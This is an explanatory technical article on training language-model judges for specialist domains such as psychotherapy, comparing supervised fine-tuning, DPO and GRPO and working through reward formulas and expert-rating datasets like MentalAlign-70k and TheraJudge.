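# Training language-model judges with preference-based reinforcement learning for specialist domains

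## Language models as judges of expert work

An LLM judge is a large language model that grades or compares answers written by people or by other models. Developers use judges because human grading is slow and, in specialist fields, expensive. In *CQA-EVAL*, Bologna, Pan and colleagues (2025) paid six physicians 25 dollars an hour to rate answers to patients' medical questions. The physicians spent about four minutes on each answer, and nearly eight when they rated it sentence by sentence. A model can judge an answer in seconds, but its judgment is useful only if it is close to an expert's. When it isn't, researchers can train the judge on existing expert ratings. Reinforcement learning, a family of methods that make a model's better-scored outputs more likely, has become a common way to do this.

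*When Can We Trust LLMs in Mental Health?* (Badawi, Rahimi and colleagues, 2026) includes a psychotherapy example in which a person writes that they struggle with negative thoughts and worries, constantly feel self-conscious and think they are fat. The reply begins by observing that they seem to be dealing with a lot of difficult thoughts and emotions. On a scale from 1 (very poor) to 5 (excellent), a clinical expert gave the reply 5 for relevance, safety and understanding, 3 for empathy, 2 for informativeness and helpfulness, and 1 for guidance. The expert evidently found that the reply was safe, on topic and accurate about the person's state of mind, but gave them almost nothing to act on.

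A judge for this task has to produce those seven numbers from the same two texts. As a function,

E(c, r) = (y₁, y₂, …, y₇),

where c is the person's message (the "context"), r is the reply, and each y is a whole number from 1 to 5. For this exchange the target is (1, 2, 5, 5, 3, 2, 5). Its average is about 3.3, but a reply that was middling in every respect would have much the same average, and so the dimensions (the separately rated aspects of quality) stay apart. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model working from written instructions alone, scored the same reply (4, 4, 5, 5, 4, 4, 5). It matched the expert exactly on three dimensions and overshot by three points on Guidance.

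### Scores, choices and reward numbers

*Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025) distinguishes pointwise judging, in which the judge rates a single answer on its own, from pairwise judging, in which it sees two answers to the same request and picks the better one. A pairwise judge only has to put the two answers in the right order, so one that scores every answer a point too high still picks the right winner. A pointwise judge has to match each score to the right level of quality. *RealMath-Eval* (2026), a study of judges that mark students' mathematical solutions, links pointwise scoring to uses that need calibrated absolute judgments, such as grading against a rubric (a written description of each dimension and of what each score on it means). Therapy is arguably another such use, because a clinic deciding whether a reply is safe enough to send learns little from a judgment that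 it is safer than some other reply.

Pairwise judging also takes more computation when the verdicts are used to train another model, because the judge must compare each candidate answer with each of the others. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) reports that training with a pairwise judge took roughly six times as long as with a pointwise judge on the same computing resources.

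Models that judge answers also differ in what they output. A reward model outputs only a number for each answer. Its developers train it on pairs of answers, one preferred and one rejected, so that the preferred answer gets the higher number. As *JudgeStealer* (2026) points out, a reward model usually gives no textual explanation, and its criteria are whatever its training data contained. A judge in the narrower sense generates text. Its user can give it a rubric, and it can write out reasons before it gives a verdict. Writing out reasons first seems to help. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, judges that reasoned first outperformed judges that did not, in both pointwise and pairwise form. Fine-tuning on examples from the target domain also helped.

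A language model draws each token (a word or piece of a word) from a probability distribution, so the same judge can give different verdicts on the same answer. The training methods below depend on this variation, because some verdicts will be closer to the expert's than others and training can favour those.

### Four ways to obtain a judge

The cheapest judge is a zero-shot judge, which is an existing model given instructions but no training on expert ratings. The prompt typically contains the user's request, the answer or answers, the criteria and sometimes a reference answer. Developers can also add a rubric, or a few worked examples with the correct verdicts, to get the style of judgment they want without changing the model's weights.

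Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) changes the model by training it to reproduce known verdicts on a set of inputs. For the exchange above, the training text would contain the scores 1, 2, 5, 5, 3, 2, 5, and each training step would raise the probability the model assigns to those digits. *Counterfactual Pairwise Augmentation Improves Small Pointwise LLM Judges* (2026) lists five general-purpose open judges, with 7 to 33 billion parameters, whose developers used SFT to make them copy either a stronger model's verdicts or people's preference votes.

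One weakness of SFT for scoring is that its usual loss function depends only on the probability of the correct digit, so it ignores how far off the wrong scores are. If the expert gave a 1, a model that leans toward 2 receives the same penalty as one that leans toward 5, provided both give the 1 equal probability. JudgeLRM, which presents a judge trained with reinforcement learning, also provides some evidence that the gains from SFT are smaller in domains that demand more reasoning.

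Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains on comparisons. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) introduced it as a way to learn from human preferences without reinforcement learning. Applied to a judge, each training example holds one input and two verdicts on it, a better one (y⁺) and a worse one (y⁻). In *FairJudge* (2026), the better verdict comes from a stronger teacher model and the worse one from the judge in training or a weaker judge. The method then computes

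p = σ( β [ log( π(y⁺) / ρ(y⁺) ) − log( π(y⁻) / ρ(y⁻) ) ] ).

π(y) is the probability that the judge in training assigns to a verdict, and ρ(y) is the probability under a fixed reference model, normally a frozen copy of the judge from before training. The logistic function σ maps any number to the range from 0 to 1, and the constant β sets how sharply p responds. At the start the two models are identical, so the bracket is zero and p is one half. Training minimizes −log p by making the better verdict more likely, relative to the worse one, than it was under the frozen copy. The comparison with that copy discourages the judge from drifting too far from its starting point.

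Direct preference optimization (DPO) scales well for training judges. *Direct Judgement Preference Optimization* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) used it to train judges of 8, 12 and 70 billion parameters on 680,000 examples. The preference pairs covered written critiques, verdicts without explanations, and what separates good responses from bad ones. Even the 8-billion-parameter judge beat GPT-4o on pairwise benchmarks.

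DPO normally trains on pairs assembled beforehand. In reinforcement learning, the judge trains on verdicts it samples itself. A rule assigns each verdict a number called the reward, and the update makes high-reward verdicts more likely. The training data therefore changes as the judge improves, so training corrects the mistakes it currently makes. *Training LLM Judges from Language Feedback via Position-Selective Self-Distillation* (2026) describes this as the dominant way to train pairwise judges, with a reward of 1 if the judge picks the answer that the reference label favours and 0 otherwise. Most of this work uses GRPO (group relative policy optimization) or a close variant, which samples several verdicts on one input and reinforces those that score above the group's average.

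A reward of 1 or 0 for the judge's choice ignores any explanation the annotator wrote of why one answer was better. It also gives every token in the judge's reasoning the same credit, including tokens in a bad argument that happened to end in the right choice.

The same data can often be used with several of the four methods, and no method is necessarily better than the one before it. *Counterfactual Pairwise Augmentation Improves Small Pointwise LLM Judges* builds pairs in which one response meets a criterion and an altered version does not, and notes that such pairs would suit DPO or GRPO without further work. The study used them only for SFT and left open whether either alternative would do better. A fair test would use the same base model and ratings and vary only the training method.

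### Why a general judge may not be enough

On everyday instructions, strong general models agree well with human raters. In *Limitations of the LLM-as-a-Judge Approach for Evaluating LLM Outputs*, Szymanski, Ziems and colleagues (2024) tested whether this holds for expert work. Experts in dietetics and mental health compared pairs of answers to questions from their own fields, and GPT-4 judged the same pairs. GPT-4 agreed with the experts 64% of the time in dietetics and 60% in mental health. Telling GPT-4 to adopt an expert persona raised agreement to 68% and 64%.

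These results are weak, since choosing at random between two answers would match the experts about half the time. But the experts agreed with one another only 75% of the time in dietetics and 72% in mental health, so GPT-4 should be compared with those rates rather than with perfect agreement. It fell 11 or 12 points short of them, and the persona closed about a third of the gap. Lay users agreed with GPT-4 80% of the time. Its preferences were apparently those of an intelligent reader with no training in the field. It missed harms that the experts noticed, and it tended to mistake detail for clarity.

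GPT-4 is several generations old, and the exact percentages are out of date. Even at the time, results varied with the question. Bologna and colleagues cite an earlier medical study in which experts agreed with a GPT judge 75% of the time about whether clinical answers were correct. In their own study, GPT-4o had the same detailed instructions as the physicians and agreed with them on correctness and relevance about as much as they agreed with one another. A general judge with a good rubric may therefore be adequate for some dimensions of specialist work. The case for training on expert ratings is strongest for qualities that a rubric fails to capture.

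Rahman, Badawi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Training Therapeutic Judges and Multi-Agent Systems for Human-Aligned Mental Health Support* that mental-health services need open models for data governance, but that small open models are usually poor at therapeutic judgment until they are trained for it.

### The therapy ratings

Training and testing such a judge takes a large set of expert scores. The therapy exchange quoted earlier comes from MentalAlign-70k, which Badawi and colleagues built from 1,000 conversations. Each conversation has one message and ten replies, one from a human source and nine from language models. Each of the 10,000 replies is scored on seven dimensions, giving 70,000 ratings. The first four dimensions form a "Cognitive Support Score" and the last three an "Affective Resonance Score".

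| Dimension | What the rater scores | A score of 1 | A score of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guidance | Structure, next steps and advice the person can act on | No meaningful direction | Specific steps or clear advice |
| Informativeness | How useful the suggestions are for this person's concern | No informative value | Rich, relevant detail |
| Relevance | Whether the reply stays on topic and suits the context | Entirely off topic | Highly focused |
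| Safety | Adherence to mental-health guidelines, with no harmful suggestions | Unsafe or ethically concerning | Fully in line with professional standards |
| Empathy | Warmth, validation and concern in the wording | No acknowledgment of feelings | Feelings fully acknowledged and validated |
| Helpfulness | Capacity to reduce distress and improve the person's emotional state | Dismissive, or likely to worsen distress | Very reassuring or calming |
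| Understanding | How accurately the reply reflects the person's emotional experience | No evidence of understanding | Clear grasp of the situation |

Helpfulness is the term most likely to mislead, because here it means emotional relief, while in most evaluations of language models a helpful answer is one that gets the task done. A reply full of sound practical advice can therefore score 5 on Guidance and 2 on Helpfulness. Helpfulness differs less sharply from Empathy, which concerns what the reply expresses. To score Helpfulness, the rater has to predict how the reply would affect a stranger.

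The messages come from three public collections of counselling material: MentalChat16K, EmoCare and CounselChat. The "human" replies may not be entirely human-written. EmoCare began as 260 sessions with human therapists, but its makers used ChatGPT to standardize the wording, and MentalChat16K contains some synthetic text. For the other nine replies, the team gave each model the same instruction to answer as a licensed psychiatrist. The models ranged from GPT-4o to Qwen-3-4B, a small open model. All the material is in English, and each conversation ends after one reply.

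Three raters with formal psychiatric training, all graduate-level or licensed professionals, scored the replies without knowing their source. Reading and scoring one conversation took five to ten minutes, or roughly four to nine seconds per score. The reported total of 80 to 170 hours is about enough for one pass through 1,000 conversations, so probably only one rater scored most replies, although the team does not say how it divided the work. Scores on some dimensions were also concentrated near the top of the scale. The nine models' average scores ranged from 4.46 to 4.96 for Safety, compared with 3.07 to 4.51 for Guidance. These high Safety scores leave comparatively few unsafe replies for a judge to learn from.

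A smaller companion study, *Assessing the Quality of Mental Health Support in LLM Responses* (Badawi, Laskar and colleagues, 2026), is stronger on the first point because it had two psychiatric-trained raters score all 4,500 model replies. It used six dimensions, with Interpretation in place of MentalAlign-70k's Relevance and Understanding, so the list of seven is one of several reasonable ways to divide therapeutic quality.

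Rahman and colleagues used expert ratings on the seven dimensions to train TheraJudge with GRPO. The judge has 7 billion parameters and is built on the open model Qwen2.5-7B. Given one message and one reply, it returns the seven scores. The team calls its data source Mental-Align-100K and describes it as 10,000 conversations, each with one message and one reply. The 1,000 conversations in MentalAlign-70k also yield 10,000 such pairs, so the two names very likely refer to the same expert ratings.

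## How group comparisons train a judge

*DeepSeekMath* (Shao, Wang and colleagues, 2024) introduced GRPO to improve a 7-billion-parameter model that solves maths problems. GRPO raised the model's accuracy on MATH, a benchmark of competition problems, from 46.8% to 51.7%.

GRPO is based on proximal policy optimization (PPO), an established reinforcement learning method for language models. PPO compares each output's reward with the expected reward, which is predicted by a second model called the value model. The value model is typically about as large as the model being trained, so it takes a lot of memory and computation. It is also hard to train, because it must make a prediction at every token, while the reward usually arrives only at the last one. GRPO drops the value model and uses the group's average reward as the expected reward.

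### One training step

A training step begins with the judge sampling a group of G verdicts on the same message and reply. A scoring rule or a reward model then gives each verdict a reward, R₁ to R_G, and the advantage of verdict i is

Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − μ) / s,

where μ is the mean of the group's rewards and s is their standard deviation:

μ = (1/G) Σᵢ Rᵢ,  s = √[ (1/G) Σᵢ (Rᵢ − μ)² ].

A positive advantage means that the verdict did better than the group's average, and a negative one that it did worse. Every token of a verdict receives the same advantage. The update then adjusts the judge's weights to increase

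J = (1/G) Σᵢ (1/Lᵢ) Σₜ [ min( uᵢₜAᵢ, clip(uᵢₜ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)Aᵢ ) − λDᵢₜ ].

The outer sum runs over the verdicts in the group, and the inner sum over the Lᵢ tokens of verdict i. The ratio uᵢₜ is the probability the judge now assigns to token t, divided by the probability it assigned when it sampled the verdict, so it starts at 1. J grows when the ratio rises for verdicts with positive advantages and falls for verdicts with negative ones.

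The clip function holds the ratio between 1 − ε and 1 + ε. If ε is 0.2, raising the probability of a token in an above-average verdict by more than 20% doesn't increase the objective any further. The limit is one-sided because the objective uses the smaller of the two terms, so if an earlier update lowered that token's probability by mistake, the full correction still applies. Clipping matters only when developers make several updates from the same batch of samples. Shao and colleagues made one update per batch, so every ratio was still 1 when they computed it.

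Dᵢₜ is the penalty for drifting from the starting model, and λ is its weight (0.04 in *DeepSeekMath*). If π is the judge's probability for a token and ρ is the probability under a frozen reference model, as in the DPO formula above, then

D = ρ/π − log(ρ/π) − 1.

D is zero when the two probabilities match and positive otherwise. Some developers leave the penalty out. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) did so in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* because the penalty's main purpose is to keep the model close to the outputs on which a learned reward model is accurate. They checked maths answers with a fixed rule instead, which has no such limit. The same argument may apply to judges rewarded by their distance from an expert's score, since that is also a fixed rule.

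### A worked example

Suppose an expert scored a reply 3 for Empathy, and the judge samples four verdicts, which score it 5, 4, 3 and 4. If the reward is the negative of the absolute error, a verdict that matches the expert's score gets 0.

| Sampled score | Reward | Reward minus mean | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | −2 | −1 | −1.41 |
| 4 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | +1 | +1.41 |
| 4 | −1 | 0 | 0 |

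The mean reward is −1 and the standard deviation is √0.5, or about 0.71. The update makes a score of 3 more likely on this input and a score of 5 less likely. The two 4s are wrong, but their reward equals the group mean, so they don't contribute to the update.

As the judge improves, the group's mean reward rises, so the same score can have a lower advantage. If the scores in a later group are 3, 4, 3 and 3, the mean reward is −0.25. The 4 now has an advantage of −1.73, and each 3 has +0.58.

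Advantages depend only on the differences between rewards within a group. For single scores, *FairJudge* uses a reward of 2 minus the absolute error, with a floor of zero. Under this reward, the four verdicts in the table would earn 0, 1, 2 and 1, but their advantages would not change, because subtracting the mean removes the added 2.

### Groups that teach nothing

If all four sampled scores are 5, every reward is −2 and every difference from the mean is zero, so the judge learns nothing from the group even though every score is off by two points. The same happens if the scores are 2, 4, 2 and 4, because each is off by one point and the reward doesn't depend on the direction of the error. In both cases the formula divides zero by zero, so training code has to set the advantage to zero or skip the group.

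GRPO also cannot reinforce a score that the judge never samples. Suppose the judge has a 10% chance of giving the correct score each time. The chance that a group of G contains at least one correct score is 1 − 0.9^G, which is 34% for a group of 4 and 81% for 16. The larger group takes about four times as much compute to generate. A graded reward reduces this problem, since a group of 5s and 4s still moves the judge toward 4, which is closer to the expert's 3.

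Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, calculated how often a group produces no update because all its samples earn the same reward. If answers are scored only as right or wrong, and p is the chance of a right answer, this happens to a group of G samples with probability p^G + (1 − p)^G. For p = 10%, that is 66% of groups of 4 and 19% of groups of 16. They applied the formula to 215,608 maths problems, using the rate at which Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, had solved each one. With groups of 8, 44% of the problems would produce no update, and with groups of 64, 17% would produce none. About 11% would produce none at any group size, because the model had solved them in all or none of its 64 attempts.

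They also calculated how large a group must be for its average update to come within 5% of an unlimited group's. It needs 11 samples if the model is right half the time, 36 if it is right 10% of the time, and 69 if it is right 5% of the time. A single group size is therefore larger than necessary for some inputs and too small for others.

These figures assume right-or-wrong rewards. When each verdict contains seven scores, 16 verdicts will rarely all earn the same reward, but one dimension can still go untrained. If the judge gives Safety a 5 in all 16 verdicts, the advantages attached to that score add up to zero, so the updates to it roughly cancel, however much the verdicts differ on Empathy or Guidance. This is a risk with the therapy ratings, where Safety scores cluster near 5. A judge that always answered 5 would usually be close, but its large errors would fall on the few unsafe replies.

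### What TheraJudge compares

The description of TheraJudge is easy to misread as saying that the judge sees several therapy replies and learns to rank them. Rahman and colleagues write of "grouped response comparisons" and describe group size as the number of response candidates per prompt. Elsewhere in their paper, a "response" is a reply to a person seeking support. The data would also allow such training, since each message in MentalAlign-70k has ten replies.

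Judging by the appendix on training, though, the judge almost certainly writes 16 sets of seven scores for a single reply and learns from how those sets compare with one another. The appendix describes the group as 16 completions sampled from the current policy, which is the model being trained, in this case the judge. Part of the reward also penalizes missing or duplicate keys in the output, which makes sense for a list of seven labelled scores but not for a therapy reply. In addition, no message has as many as 16 replies.

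The training run was small. Rahman and colleagues trained on 8,000 pairs of a message and a reply, and kept 2,000 for testing. They split the data by message and used semantic similarity to keep close variants of the training messages out of the test set. The judge made one pass through the training pairs in about two hours on two Nvidia H100 data-centre processors, with a maximum context of 1,536 tokens. With groups of 16, that means about 128,000 verdicts, or about 18 per second, which is plausible because a verdict's seven scores take few tokens.

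The team compared four open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters under the same training procedure to choose a starting model. Qwen2.5-7B did best. Llama 3.1-8B performed comparably and improved similarly when trained as the judge, so the method probably does not depend on one model family. The team chose groups of 16 after also trying 4 and 8.

They wanted a starting model that was already a capable judge, and the sampling arithmetic above suggests why. In mathematics, Shao and colleagues similarly found that GRPO made the model's most frequent answer right more often but did not raise the chance that at least one of several attempts was right. They concluded that training had mainly made the model more likely to give correct answers it could already produce.

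It is less clear whether TheraJudge went through supervised fine-tuning (SFT) first. Rahman and colleagues refer to a "zero-shot initializer", which suggests that reinforcement learning began directly from the general model, but they also describe a progression from zero-shot through SFT to GRPO. In *DeepSeekMath* and *FairJudge*, SFT came first. TheraJudge's lead over the SFT judge measures what GRPO adds to SFT if the same order was used here, or how GRPO compares as a replacement for SFT if it was not.

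### Preference without ranked pairs

Rahman and colleagues call their training preference-based. A "preference" here is an ordering that follows from the rewards, and GRPO does not require anyone to rank two verdicts. In the worked example, 3 beats 4 and 4 beats 5 because 3 is closest to the single expert score and 5 is farthest from it.

Reward models and DPO do start from labelled comparisons. Most reward models rest on the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons. It gives the probability that answer a beats answer b as

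P(a beats b) = 1 / (1 + e^−(Rₐ − R_b)),

where Rₐ and R_b are the scores the reward model assigns. A lead of one point means a 73% chance of winning, and a lead of two points 88%. Training adjusts the scores to make the labelled choices as probable as possible. Only differences enter the formula, so adding 10 to every score would change nothing. A Bradley–Terry score therefore says which answer is better but has no fixed level such as "3 out of 5". DPO uses the same formula with β log(π/ρ) in place of each score, which is why it needs labelled pairs but no separate reward model.

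Shao and colleagues put these training methods on a common footing. Each one pushes the model toward or away from certain outputs, and the methods differ in where the outputs come from and how large the push is. For a judge, the comparison looks like this, with p as the probability in the DPO formula above and the drift penalty left out:

| Method | What the developer supplies | Verdicts used in training | Size of the push |
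|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | The correct verdict | The correct verdict | 1 for every verdict |
| DPO | A pair labelled better and worse | The same pair, usually assembled beforehand | Proportional to 1 − p, toward the better verdict and away from the worse |
| GRPO | A way to score any verdict | G new samples from the current judge | Aᵢ, positive or negative |

In DPO, the gradient from a pair of verdicts shrinks as the judge comes to favour the better one, so further training on that pair changes the judge little.

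Some evidence suggests that training on samples from the current model, as GRPO does, helps. Shao and colleagues fine-tuned a 1.3-billion-parameter maths model on its own correct answers, sampling them from the initial model in one run and from the current model in the other. The runs performed similarly early on, but the one using current samples later moved clearly ahead. GRPO did better still, which the team attributed to its ability to penalize bad answers and to adjust how strongly it reinforces or penalizes each answer according to the reward.

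Developers can also combine the methods. *FairJudge* used SFT, then DPO, then GRPO. On a test set with human labels, the full judge agreed with people 76.8% of the time, compared with 69.6% for the untrained model. Agreement was 74.1% without SFT, 75.7% without DPO and 74.5% without GRPO. These numbers do not show that GRPO is better than DPO, because the two stages had different data and purposes. The DPO pairs taught the judge to ignore features such as an answer's length or position, while the GRPO rewards discouraged contradictions between its pointwise and pairwise verdicts.

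### The trouble with dividing by the standard deviation

Dividing by the standard deviation puts every group on the same scale, but it also changes how much each input counts. Liu and colleagues pointed out that questions on which nearly all samples succeed, or nearly all fail, have small standard deviations and so get extra weight, which they called a difficulty bias. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to reinforcement learning for language models, illustrates this with a group of eight that splits 7 to 1. With right-or-wrong rewards, that group's standard deviation is 0.33, against 0.5 for an even split, so the division multiplies its differences by about 3 and the even group's by 2.

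The guide overstates the bias when it concludes that nearly decided questions produce the strongest signal and contested ones hardly any. Bay and Yearick proved that, for right-or-wrong rewards, the size of a group's whole update is proportional to s with division by s and to s² without it. An even split gives the largest update in both cases, provided right and wrong answers differ by as much in each group. The 7-to-1 group's update is 66% as large as an evenly split group's with the division and 44% as large without it.

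Measurements from real training also suggest a moderate effect. *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?* (2026) tracked 901 prompts through five training runs with groups of 8. Among groups that produced an update, the division multiplied differences by 2.84 on average for the hardest prompts and by 2.43 for easy ones, a gap of about 17%.

For a judge that gives graded scores, it may matter more that the division also removes the size of the error. Suppose the expert gave Safety a 1 and the judge samples 1, 1, 1 and 2. The advantages are +0.58 for each 1 and −1.73 for the 2. If the last sample is 5 instead of 2, the advantages are the same. GRPO still separates near misses from bad ones within a group, but a lone four-point error in one group counts no more than a lone one-point error in another. The division also magnifies trivial differences between rewards to the same scale as large ones, and *Reinforcement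 Learning* (2024), a general overview of the field, warns that dividing by a small standard deviation can make updates unstable.

Liu and colleagues proposed a simple fix, Dr. GRPO ("GRPO done right"), which uses Rᵢ − μ alone as the advantage. In the Safety example, the mistaken 2 would have an advantage of −0.75 and the mistaken 5 one of −3. Dr. GRPO also drops the division by Lᵢ, the number of tokens. That division spreads the penalty for a long wrong output over more tokens, so it favours long wrong outputs over short ones. Removing it matters for judges that write out their reasons, but probably very little for TheraJudge, whose verdicts should all be about the same length.

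In a test on a 1.5-billion-parameter maths model, Dr. GRPO made wrong answers much shorter while preserving accuracy. *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs* (2026) separately tested removing the division by the standard deviation, using an 8-billion-parameter model trained to express its uncertainty. The change raised the score for that ability by 0.06 on average across tasks.

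The extra weight on difficult inputs can also be useful. Bay and Yearick simulated training on 6,000 problems, using one adjustable number per problem instead of a language model. GRPO raised the success rate on the hardest quarter to 99%, while Dr. GRPO reached 88%. DAPO, a variant that replaces unanimous groups with new samples, was fastest but needed 3.5 times as many samples. A developer who cares most about rare, hard cases might reasonably keep the division.

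The group mean can also be biased, and dropping the division by the standard deviation does not fix that. *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* (2026) shows that the bias appears once groups whose scores are all right or all wrong are excluded. If a judge is right 10% of the time, scores in the remaining groups of four are right 29% of the time on average. A correct score then gets too small an advantage, because correct scores are more common in these groups than in the judge's scores overall. Dividing by the standard deviation rescales this error but does not remove it.

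Garg, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *CoRPO*, argue that using the mean as a baseline can reward a wrong output for being less wrong than the rest. If the expert gave 3 and the judge samples 5, 5, 5 and 4, the 4 has an advantage of +1.73. They put a floor under the mean, equal to the lowest reward that counts as correct. With a floor of −0.5 and no division by the standard deviation, the 4 would get −0.5 and each 5 would get −1.5. They tested this on models that rate solutions to maths and coding problems. Models trained with the floor on coding did better on maths than GRPO-trained ones, and those trained with it on maths did better on coding. The idea transfers less well to therapy, because a 4 is better than a 5 when the expert gave 3, and there is no obvious point at which an Empathy score becomes incorrect.

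Adding several rewards together before normalizing them loses further information. Suppose a group has two verdicts, each scored on two pass-or-fail tests. If one verdict fails both tests and the other passes one, the totals are 0 and 1 and the advantages are −1 and +1. If the other verdict passes both tests, the totals are 0 and 2, but the advantages are still −1 and +1. *JudgePanel* (2026) trains a compact judge with a variant called GDPO, which normalizes each reward separately and then adds the results. The advantages then change to −2 and +2 in the second case only, and a final rescaling across the whole batch preserves this difference. TheraJudge also has two rewards, one for output format and one for the scores. Rahman and colleagues do not state whether they normalized them separately, or whether they kept the division by the standard deviation.

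## How expert ratings enter the reward

GRPO makes a judge's better-rewarded verdicts more likely, whatever the reward measures. Whether the judge moves toward the experts therefore depends on how their ratings enter the reward. If y is the judge's verdict on a reply and y* is the expert's, the reward R has to satisfy

R(y*, y*) > R(y, y*) for every y other than y*.

A verdict that exactly matches the expert's scores must receive a higher reward than any other verdict, whatever those scores are. The negative absolute error in the worked example above meets this condition because it is zero for an exact match and negative for every other verdict. A reader can test any published formula by computing the reward for an exact match and looking for a verdict that receives more.

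### TheraJudge's published formula

TheraJudge's published reward fails this test. It adds a format check, F, to a weighted sum of the seven scores that the judge itself predicts:

R = F + 0.10y₁ + 0.10y₂ + 0.10y₃ + 0.20y₄ + 0.25y₅ + 0.15y₆ + 0.10y₇.

The scores follow the order of the table of dimensions, from Guidance (y₁) to Understanding (y₇). No expert rating appears in the formula. Suppose the expert scored a reply 3, 3, 5, 5, 3, 3, 5. Leaving F aside, a judge that gives those same scores earns 3.8, while one that gives all fives earns 5.0. Giving all fives therefore earns the highest reward on every reply, even one the expert found dangerous.

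The reported results don't look like those of a judge trained this way. TheraJudge's typical error on the test replies was 0.82 points, compared with 0.96 for the SFT version. Pushing a strict judge's scores upward could explain that improvement, because many of the experts' scores are near the top of the scale. But TheraJudge also agreed better with the experts on all seven dimensions about which systems wrote the better replies, and a judge that gives everything a 5 can't tell systems apart. The actual training very probably used the expert scores in some way.

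Each y in the formula may have been meant to stand for how closely a predicted score matches the expert's. The formula may instead belong to a different model. A weighted sum of scores is a sensible reward for a model that writes therapy replies, as long as a separate judge supplies the scores. It is less likely that the expert ratings entered only through an earlier round of SFT, because GRPO would then have pushed the scores upward and probably away from the experts' ratings.

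The paper alone is not enough to confirm which reward the team used. The team says it released its code on GitHub as vis-nlp/TheraAlign, and the reward function there should show which one it was.

A small change would repair the formula:

R = F − Σₖ wₖ |yₖ − yₖ*|,

where wₖ is the weight of dimension k. For the reply above, an exact match now earns F and straight fives earn F − 1.2.

### How much each error costs

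Rewards that meet the condition can still train a judge differently. The pointwise reward in *FairJudge* is 2 minus the absolute error, with a floor of zero. It is highest for an exact match, but it is zero for misses of two, three or four points. If the expert gave Safety a 1 and the judge samples only 3s, 4s and 5s, the reward does not push the judge toward the 3.

The choice of error measure also matters when the judge is unsure. Suppose a set of replies look alike to the judge, and the expert gave 45% of them a 5 for Safety, 15% a 4 and 40% a 1. The score with the highest expected reward depends on the formula:

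| Reward | Best single score for these replies |
|---|---|
| 1 for an exact match, 0 otherwise | 5 |
| Negative absolute error | 4 |
| Negative squared error | 3 |

An exact-match reward encourages the judge to give the most common score, absolute error the median, and squared error the whole number nearest the mean. Squared error may suit Safety because it makes the judge more cautious about replies it cannot distinguish from dangerous ones. But it can also lead the judge to give a score of 3 that the expert never gave. Dividing advantages by the standard deviation reduces the difference between absolute and squared error.

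### Order, level and confidence in JudgeLRM

Chen, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *JudgeLRM*, used a reward that combines the order of two answers with the level of their scores. Their judge reads a request and two answers, reasons in writing, and gives each answer a score from 1 to 10. A correctly formatted output earns 1 point, and format errors cost up to 1 point. The other three terms compare the scores with the label, meaning the reference scores in the training data:

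- The relation term is 2 if the judge puts the answers in the same order as the label, and −1.5 if it does not.
- The absolute term is 1 if both scores match exactly. It is 0.6 if the order is right and the two errors add up to at most 2 points, and 0 otherwise.
- The confidence term is 0.2 if the order is right and the gap between the judge's scores is at least as wide as the gap in the label.

If the label is 8 for the first answer and 5 for the second, some possible verdicts earn the following rewards:

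| Judge's scores | Relation | Absolute | Confidence | Total, with 1 for format |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 and 5 | 2 | 1 | 0.2 | 4.2 |
| 7 and 5 | 2 | 0.6 | 0 | 3.6 |
| 10 and 1 | 2 | 0 | 0.2 | 3.2 |
| 5 and 4 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 3.0 |
| 6 and 7 | −1.5 | 0 | 0 | −0.5 |

The exact match earns the most, so this reward passes the test. Ranking the two answers correctly matters far more than matching their exact scores, since reversing them lowers the reward by at least 3.5 points. As a side effect, the confidence term can reward exaggeration. Scores of 10 and 1 earn more than scores of 5 and 4, even though they are off by six points in total rather than four.

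Chen and colleagues trained on 100,000 examples from a dataset called JudgeLM, whose labels come from GPT-4 rather than from people. They started from Qwen2.5-7B, the same model family and size as TheraJudge, and used reinforcement learning alone. They then tested the judge on JudgeLM and on PandaLM, a set of about 1,000 comparisons with human labels. The results below are F1 scores, which balance false verdicts against missed ones:

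| Judge | F1 on human labels | F1 on GPT-4 labels |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, untrained | 59.8 | 78.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B with SFT on the same data | 68.0 | 83.1 |
| JudgeLRM-7B | 75.1 | 84.7 |
| GPT-4 | 61.8 | not reported |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 72.5 | not reported |

The judge trained with reinforcement learning beat the SFT judge by 7 points on the human labels but by less than 2 on the kind of labels both had trained on. This suggests that reinforcement learning mainly improved generalization rather than imitation of GPT-4. Whether the reinforcement-learning judge also beats DeepSeek-R1, a much larger reasoning model, depends on the measure. DeepSeek-R1 agreed with the human label slightly more often (78.7% against 78.3%).

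The absolute and confidence terms, which use more than the order of the answers, seem to matter. Removing them lowered F1 on the human labels from 75.1 to 70.4, erasing about two thirds of the lead over SFT. Adding a small bonus for longer reasoning lowered F1 to 71.3.

*JudgePanel* later tested JudgeLRM-7B on four other benchmarks, where it averaged 59.1%, slightly below the 60.1% of the untrained Qwen2.5-7B. The gains on PandaLM evidently did not carry over, so a specialist team should test a trained judge on its own experts' ratings before relying on it.

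### The same pair in both orders

Pairwise judges often favour an answer because of its position, so swapping the two answers can change the winner. Xu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *J4R*, addressed this by grouping verdicts from both orders together rather than changing the label. They show the judge each pair in both orders, sample 16 verdicts for each order, and treat all 32 as answers to the same question. A correct choice earns 1 and a wrong one 0, with 0.5 added or subtracted for format.

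The advantage of a verdict has two parts:

A = (R − μ_both) / s_both + (R − μ_order) / s_order.

The first part compares the verdict with all 32, and the second compares it with the 16 that saw the answers in the same order.

The pooled comparison helps correct a judge that always picks the first answer. Such a judge is right all 16 times when the better answer comes first and wrong all 16 times when it comes second. Ordinary GRPO would treat these as two separate groups, and the judge would learn nothing from either because the rewards within each are equal. In the pooled group, every correct choice has an advantage of +1 and every wrong one −1, so the judge learns to stop picking the first answer when the second is better.

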